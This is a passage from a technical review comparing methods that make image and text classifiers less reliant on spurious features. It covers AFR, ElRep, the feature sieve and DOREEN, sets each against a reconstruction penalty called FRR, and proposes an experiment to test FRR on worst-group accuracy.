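Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the ERM network's errors to find the minority groups. Their method, AFR, trains the network on 80% of the training set and retrains the head on the other 20%. In the second step, each example has a weight proportional to

β exp(−γp),

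where p is the probability that the ERM network gave to the correct class, β corrects for class imbalance and γ sets how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 34 times as much as one with p = 0.9. On Waterbirds, this setting gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. A further penalty keeps the new head near the old one.

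Qiu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, taking most of the figures for ERM and the group-balanced head from earlier papers:

| Dataset | ERM | AFR | Group-balanced head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, and the spurious attribute is which of two collections an image comes from. Average accuracy on this task fell from 95.3% to 70.1%, which the worst-group figure doesn't show.

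AFR needs some group labels, because Qiu and colleagues chose γ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. But on Waterbirds, five labelled examples were enough to get nearly the full gain.

AFR falls short on CelebA because the second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst and takes most of the extra weight. Group-balanced weights on the same data gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the weights from the class labels and the ERM predictions, but it could not balance the groups either. The ERM predictions apparently do not contain enough information to identify blond men.

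AFR needs exceptions to the spurious cue, so it has nothing useful to reweight in a training set where every swan is white and every bear is black. FRR can in principle work there. When there are exceptions, the two methods may conflict. AFR can make the head weight shape more heavily than colour, and the reconstruction term would then push the two weights back towards equality, because a head that ignores colour reconstructs colour badly. The same applies to group-balanced data, where the best head for the worst group ignores colour, so adding FRR to an already balanced loss could lower worst-group accuracy.

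### How much weight to give the rarer class

Balancing the classes usually means weighting each class by the inverse of its size. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when the head has few training examples. They study two Gaussian classes and a squared loss. If a fraction π of the examples belongs to the rarer class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the best weight for the rarer class is

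R + (R − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where R = (1 − π)/π.

With π = 0.2 and five examples per feature, R is 4 but the best weight is 7. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class with this weight. Discarding examples of the common class until both classes are the same size gives 9.1%, because the head then has less data. When δ is larger than 2π, no weight makes the two classes' errors equal.

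These results concern the worst class, not the worst group. A head can treat the two classes equally and still misclassify most blond men. The results still help set up a fair comparison, because a badly weighted class-balanced head would make FRR-L look better than it is.

Stromberg and colleagues also found that real features vary along very few dimensions. In ResNet-34 networks, three directions accounted for 99% of the variance in a CelebA task about straight hair, and two did in a task of telling trucks from aeroplanes. Two logits could then reconstruct the features with very little squared error, so the penalty would have little left to improve. The small part that is lost could easily include a core feature, since five of 512 equally scaled features hold only about 1% of the variance. This is another reason to prefer the maximum norm with standardised features.

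### What other penalties on the features achieve

The closest relatives of FRR with published worst-group results are penalties on the penultimate features. ElRep, by Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, trains the whole network with the loss

cross-entropy + λ₁‖F‖_* + λ₂‖F‖_F²,

where F is the matrix of features for a batch. The nuclear norm, ‖F‖_*, is the sum of the matrix's singular values and favours features that occupy few directions. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖F‖_F², is the sum of all the squared features. Wen and colleagues add it because the nuclear norm alone tends to keep one of several correlated core features and drop the rest.

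The nuclear norm penalises each copy of a feature less when the feature has more copies, which could hurt a core feature with few copies. If a backbone has 462 identical colour features and 50 identical shape features on the same scale, and colour and shape are uncorrelated, the norm is proportional to √462 + √50. Removing one colour feature lowers this sum by 0.023, and removing one shape feature lowers it by 0.071. The norm therefore penalises each shape feature about three times as much as each colour feature. FRR with the maximum norm does not have this bias.

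ElRep raised worst-group accuracy over published ERM results from 70.0% to 79.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.0% to 52.6% on CelebA and from 58.2% to 60.5% on CivilComments. Wen and colleagues also ran their own control with ordinary weight decay on the head, which scored 78.9% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on CelebA. Compared with this control, ElRep's gain is only 0.9 points on Waterbirds, down from 9.8, but still 7.8 points on CelebA. Using either of ElRep's two norms alone gave slightly lower accuracy on CelebA than the published ERM result.

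Part of the CelebA gain may come from class balance. As Wen and colleagues increased either penalty, accuracy rose for blond people and fell for everyone else. When they cut the non-blond pictures to about 1% of the original number, the pattern reversed. So the penalty seems to favour whichever class is rare, which class balancing does more directly. An FRR penalty could have a similar side effect, so it needs a class-balanced control. Wen and colleagues also stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest, so even this method used group labels for model selection.

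Park and colleagues' method, SCER, uses group labels to penalise the spurious direction directly. It estimates that direction from the difference between group means within a class, and the core direction from the difference between classes that share an attribute. It then adds λ₁S − λ₂C, where S is the spurious term and C the core term, to a loss that already focuses on the worst group. SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI.

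Much of the gain comes from the worst-group loss. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, accuracy was 70.7% with neither extra term, 71.6% with either one and 72.8% with both. The terms mattered more when fewer digits broke this pattern. When colour matched the label 99% of the time, SCER reached 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%. When one group was missing from training, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%.

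Park and colleagues also tested ElRep on datasets that its inventors had not used. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, its worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, against 82.6% for ERM. On MultiNLI it only equalled ERM, at 66.8%. A penalty applied without identifying the spurious feature can evidently raise worst-group accuracy on some datasets and lower it on others, and FRR is such a penalty.

SCER suggests that FRR could get the missing information from a few labelled examples, by estimating the spurious direction and removing it from the features that the decoder has to reconstruct. No one appears to have tried this. In the toy data only shape would remain, so the penalty would favour a head that uses shape alone. If every group has examples, fitting a group-balanced head is simpler. But if the data include polar bears and no black swans, the groups can't be balanced, while the colour direction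 can still be estimated by comparing the two kinds of bear.

### A test of FRR on the worst group

The missing experiment is cheap, because it needs one set of trained backbones and several new heads for each.

| Head | Data for the head | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Original head, not retrained | Starting point |
| Cross-entropy | Held-out data as it comes | Effect of retraining |
| Cross-entropy | Same data, classes balanced | Gain available without group labels |
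| FRR-L | Held-out data as it comes | Effect of the reconstruction term |
| FRR-L | Same data, classes balanced | Whether FRR adds to class balance |
| Cross-entropy | Same data, groups balanced | Approximate upper limit |

The held-out data should come from the training set. This matters most on Waterbirds, where the validation set has a much better group balance than the training set. All the retrained heads should get the same number of examples, so that the group-balanced head does not perform worse merely because it had fewer.

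Each head needs tuning twice with the same number of trials, once by average accuracy within each class and once by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The difference between the two results shows how much of the gain depends on group labels. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, fine-tuning the ERM head on randomly chosen pictures gave 80.2% worst-group accuracy when group labels were used to choose the settings, while the class-balanced head scored 73.7% without any group labels. Some of that difference may come from the tuning.

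Three of the four benchmarks have two classes. The classifier should use a single logit for these, so that FRR cannot store the core feature in a shift shared by two logits. The test should also compare the maximum norm with squared error on standardised features.

Small groups make the results noisy. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three points from the choice of test pictures alone. LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced head also varied by 2.8 points between runs. Ten backbones would be a reasonable minimum, with every head fitted to each so that differences between heads are paired. Accuracy for every group, together with S and C, would show whether FRR-L makes the head rely less on the spurious feature or only trades errors in one group for errors in another.

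The test is worth repeating with every exception removed from the training and held-out data, so that class balancing and AFR have no minority examples to emphasise. Waterbirds is a good dataset to start with, because Kirichenko and colleagues showed, by testing on plain backgrounds, that a network trained without exceptions can still recognise the birds.

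## Comparing the term with other objectives that make a classifier use more features

FRR keeps the simple feature in use and is meant to add others. Some alternatives are designed to remove the simple feature instead, and most of them change the backbone, not just the head. The right choice depends on where the network loses the core feature and whether anyone can identify the spurious feature.

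### Reconstruction elsewhere in the network

*Self Identity Mapping* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2025) uses reconstruction inside the backbone. It attaches a small decoder G_l to each block of layers l and trains it to rebuild the block's input, z_{l−1}, from its output, z_l. The extra loss is the mean squared error between z_{l−1} and G_l(z_l), summed over the blocks. A version that needs less computation samples a fraction of the positions in the image and compares projected, normalised features.

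This penalty trains the backbone to pass information from block to block. It does not constrain the head, which can ignore shape even if the backbone preserves it. Cai and colleagues report gains in image classification, few-shot learning and domain generalisation, but these are only indirect evidence about spurious features.

Cai and colleagues treat the target z_{l−1} as a constant when they compute gradients, which is worth trying in FRR-FLFT. A constant target would stop the backbone from lowering the penalty by moving a feature directly towards its reconstruction. It might also remove some of the benefit on MNIST-CIFAR-10, where that movement probably helped.

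The closest relative of FRR-L is a linear autoencoder from Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. It splits a frozen feature vector z into z_y for the label, z_c for the background and z_n for everything else, and a linear decoder rebuilds z from all three. The loss is

cross-entropy(label) + cross-entropy + 10‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 · HSIC(z_y, z_c),

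where ẑ is the reconstruction and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between two vectors. The three parts have as many dimensions as z in total, so there is no bottleneck like FRR's k logits. The backbone does not change, and the new head uses z_y alone.

On Waterbirds, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 78.7%. Keeping only the top 20 principal components of z_y raised it to 81.7%. But the method needs a background label for every training picture because it trains on equally sized groups.

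When Darbinyan and colleagues applied PCA to the original features in the same experiments, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3%. The directions of greatest variance usually included spurious features, which is a reason to avoid squared error in FRR on real networks as well as in the toy data.

Keeping only the 100 ResNet-50 features that responded most to the bird relative to the background gave 67.7%. This selection worked much less well after a random rotation of the feature space, and it did not help with DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. The maximum norm also depends on the axes. If every feature mixes bird and background, limiting the largest error does not specifically preserve information about the bird. FRR may therefore suit a ResNet-50 better than DINOv2.

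Chroma-VAE, a method from 2022, reconstructs the picture itself using a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The reconstruction loss therefore acts on the backbone. The code has two parts. During training, a classifier receives only the first part while the decoder receives both, so the shortcut tends to end up in the first part. Chroma-VAE then freezes the encoder, discards this classifier and fits a new one to the second part.

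In one test on CelebA's blond-hair task, most training pictures of blond people had an added blue patch. When the patch appeared on pictures of everyone else instead, an ordinary classifier scored 4.5% and Chroma-VAE scored 87.2%. A VAE with a classifier attached in the ordinary way scored 4.7%, so the gain came from splitting the code, not from reconstruction alone. Removing a feature instead of balancing it helps when the first classifier picks up a spurious feature such as the blue patch, but hurts when it picks up the core feature.

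### Training a diverse set of classifiers

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many small classifiers on shared features and penalise them for relying on the same ones. For classifiers g_i and g_j and feature vectors h, the loss is

Σ_i cross-entropy(g_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_h ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h),

where ∇g is the gradient of the classifier's highest score with respect to the features. For linear classifiers with one logit, the second term is just the dot product of their weights. One classifier can reduce it by using only colour while another uses only shape.

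Copied features weaken this penalty. If the backbone holds five copies of colour, five classifiers can each use a different copy, and all the dot products are zero. This may be part of why the method benefits from a large set.

The main test used collages of four pictures, one from each of four datasets, and all four pictures predicted the label in training. None of 32 ordinary networks with different random seeds did better than chance on any part except the MNIST digit. Among 32 classifiers trained with the penalty, the best for each part scored 95.6% on the digits, 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 61.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The upper limits on accuracy for this architecture were 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%, respectively.

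These scores depend on identifying the best classifier for each part. Teney and colleagues say this requires information beyond the training distribution, such as a small OOD validation set. Using ordinary validation data can even lead to choosing the wrong model. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) used the same gradient penalty and found models with higher OOD accuracy but lower accuracy on the training distribution.

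Someone with a few pictures of black swans could use them to choose the classifier that relies on shape, and so do better on black swans than with FRR's equal weighting. When no such information is available, FRR has the advantage of producing a single classifier.

Related methods train classifiers to disagree with each other on unlabelled OOD images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves that diversity alone is not enough for good OOD accuracy, and finds that the results depend heavily on the architecture and pretraining. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for separate OOD images and extends the approach to ImageNet.

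### Removing what a simple model can find

The feature sieve, from Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, erases simple features from the early layers. It attaches a small auxiliary network partway up the backbone and alternates between two steps:

```
usual step:    train the main network on the labels;
               train the auxiliary network on the labels,
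               without passing its gradient to the backbone
every F steps: freeze the auxiliary network;
               train the layers below it so that it gives
               every class the same probability
```

A feature counts as simple if the auxiliary network can decode it at the depth where the network is attached, so the network's position and size determine how complex a feature the sieve can erase.

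In tests on MNIST-CIFAR, the photograph's class could be partly recovered from an ERM network's early layers, but less so from its later ones. Unlike FRR-L, the sieve can act on the early layers, where more of that information remains. Linear probes on several layers would show which method is more promising.

However, erasing the digit did not guarantee that the network learned to use the photograph. With settings chosen to favour the photograph, accuracy with random digits was 62.4%, against 58.1% for ERM. With random photographs it fell to 48.9%, so the network no longer used the digit, but it had learned little more from the photograph than ERM had.

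BAR is a set of photographs of six activities whose usual backgrounds change in the test set. The sieve scored 65.8% on it without any out-of-distribution validation data. ERM scored 35.3%, but ERM with self-supervised pretraining scored 60.9%. Tiwari and Shenoy started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may explain much of the 30-point gap between the sieve and plain ERM.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Joshi, Shah and Verma, 2025) proposes a modified sieve, a penalty on correlations between neurons and a form of self-supervised augmentation. The correlation penalty is the most relevant to FRR because it directly discourages neurons from duplicating each other. The paper tests all three methods on a custom dataset, so its results are hard to compare with those of other work.

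Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, train a simple model first and then penalise the final model for depending on it. If S is the simple model's output and M the final model's, the loss has the form

cross-entropy(M, y) + λ I(M; S | y),

where the second term is the information that the two outputs share beyond the label y. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces reliance on spurious features in certain settings, and they report better OOD and subgroup results on real data.

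In the toy data, the noise in colour is independent of the noise in shape, so if the simple model reads only colour, this penalty is zero exactly when the final model ignores colour. The final model would then classify every black swan correctly, unlike FRR's balanced head. But if the simple model had learned shape, the penalty would push the final model away from shape, which is the core feature. The penalty also shares one of FRR's limits. If the simple model gives every swan the same output, the shared information is zero and the penalty has no effect.

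### Making the features themselves diverse

Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, cite FRR's inventors on feature replication and try to prevent it while the backbone trains. Their method, DOREEN, trains two networks side by side, joins their penultimate features and fits a new head to the result. Each network's loss combines cross-entropy with a diversity term based on the determinant of a similarity matrix K. The entry for features i and j is

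K_ij = exp(−‖a_i − a_j‖² / 2σ²),

where a_i lists the values of feature i over a sample of pictures. For two features with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero for exact copies and close to one for very different features. The paper adds this determinant to a loss that training minimises, which would reward copies, so the printed sign is probably a slip.

The supplement to *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* also contains some independent evidence for feature replication. During ERM training on Coloured MNIST, the number of features that tracked colour or shape soon levelled off, but the features within each group kept becoming more alike. This happened in both groups, so it is stronger evidence that training replicates features than that it replicates only simple ones.

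The richer features helped little with an ERM head. On the standard Coloured MNIST, it scored 12.4% with ERM features and 17.7% with DOREEN features. When Leng and colleagues trained the head with V-REX, which penalises differences in loss between training environments, the scores rose to 66.0% and 69.6% respectively. Most of the improvement came from training the head differently, which fits FRR's premise that the head is often the weak point.

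Leng and colleagues also tested several other methods with the same V-REX stage, so these accuracies are comparable. Each accuracy is the lowest over three test sets with different links between colour and label.

| Features | Colour more predictive | Shape more predictive | Colour always predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 81.2% | 49.0% |
| Two independent networks | 65.4% | 82.5% | 51.5% |
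| Diverse classifiers | 65.3% | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| One network with a diversity penalty | 68.8% | 85.1% | 55.3% |
| DOREEN | 69.6% | 85.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising similar features helped more than penalising similar classifiers, as expected if copies are the problem. Adding a second network improved little on a diversity penalty within one network. In the last column, DOREEN's 56.7% is the best result from 36 combinations of settings in the supplement's main grid. The 36 combinations average 55.3%, the same as the single network.

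In that column's experiment, colour always predicted the label in the training data. No method could find the core feature from this data, so Leng and colleagues trained the heads on data from the test distribution.

Selecting one of the original diverse classifiers, instead of training a new head, gave an accuracy of only 11.5% in the first column, even when the selection used test-distribution data. The new head reached 65.3%, so the shared features evidently supported a much better classifier than any of the original ones.

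### Which method needs what

None of these comparisons includes FRR, so the choice has to rest on what each method requires and assumes.

| Method | Labels or data beyond the class labels | Extra training | Final model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRR | None | Head, then optionally backbone | One network | Backbone encodes the core feature, which varies separately from the spurious one |
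| Self Identity Mapping | None | Decoders alongside the backbone | One network | None about spurious features |
| Chroma-VAE | None | VAE, then a new head | One network | First classifier picks up the shortcut |
| Linear autoencoder | Spurious attribute of every training picture | Linear encoder and head | One network | A linear map can separate core from spurious |
| Diverse classifiers | OOD information to select one | Up to 96 small classifiers | One chosen classifier | At least one relies on the core feature |
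| Feature sieve | None, though OOD validation data help | Auxiliary network and backbone | One network | Early layers reveal the spurious feature |
| Penalty on a simple model | None for the penalty | Simple model, then final model | One network | Simple model learns the spurious feature |
| DOREEN | Environment labels or balanced data for the head | Two backbones and a new head | Two joined backbones | Head's training can identify the core feature |

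"None" refers to the training objective. Most of these methods, including FRR, have settings that are easier to choose with group labels or OOD data.

If the probe on balanced data shows that the core feature reaches the last layer, FRR-L takes the least compute to try of these methods. If the feature disappears in the later layers, the sieve or a diversity penalty is more suitable. When a few labelled counterexamples are available, it makes sense to fit or select a head with them before trying any unsupervised penalty.

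### More spurious features can also help

FRR might raise OOD accuracy without making the classifier rely more on core features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can do better on OOD data by using many spurious features, because each then has less influence.

They give the example of a brown dog on grass. In training, every dog was black and indoors, every cow stood on grass and every camel was brown. One model uses shape and background and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another uses shape and fur and gives them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.3 for camel, so the combined model correctly predicts "dog".

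Lin and colleagues also analyse two models that share no features, each using two core features and three spurious ones. After the shift, each spurious feature points to a random class with probability p. The combined model's error is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, or 2.7% at p = 0.9. They give p³/9 for each model alone, or 8.1%. But their formula for the combined model counts half of all ties as errors, and applying the same rule to a single model gives 5p³/27, or 13.5%, so combining the models reduces error by more than they state.

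One test of the idea used MNIST digits with 32 coloured patches added to each. Every patch predicted the label in training. At one level of shift, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% individually and 78.6% when combined. With a single coloured cue, combining networks brought little gain because both had learned the same cue.

FRR could have a similar effect within one network. Suppose a two-class head relies on one heavily copied cue that is right 70% of the time in a new domain. If FRR made the head weigh three such cues equally, and they failed independently, their majority vote would be right 78.4% of the time. With five cues, the vote would be right 83.7% of the time, even though the head used no core features.

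This could explain part of the DomainBed gain, since a new domain changes many cues at once. It would also fit the smaller benefit of adding FRR to SWAD, because Lin and colleagues also attribute the benefit of averaging weights to combining more spurious features. The gains on Coloured MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR-10 need another explanation, because each dataset has only one planted shortcut. Comparing FRR-L with a cross-entropy head on digits with one patch and with 32 would help separate the two effects. If the gain appeared only with 32 patches, FRR would mostly be spreading the classifier's reliance over more spurious cues, and there would be little reason to expect it to help a worst group defined by a single cue.
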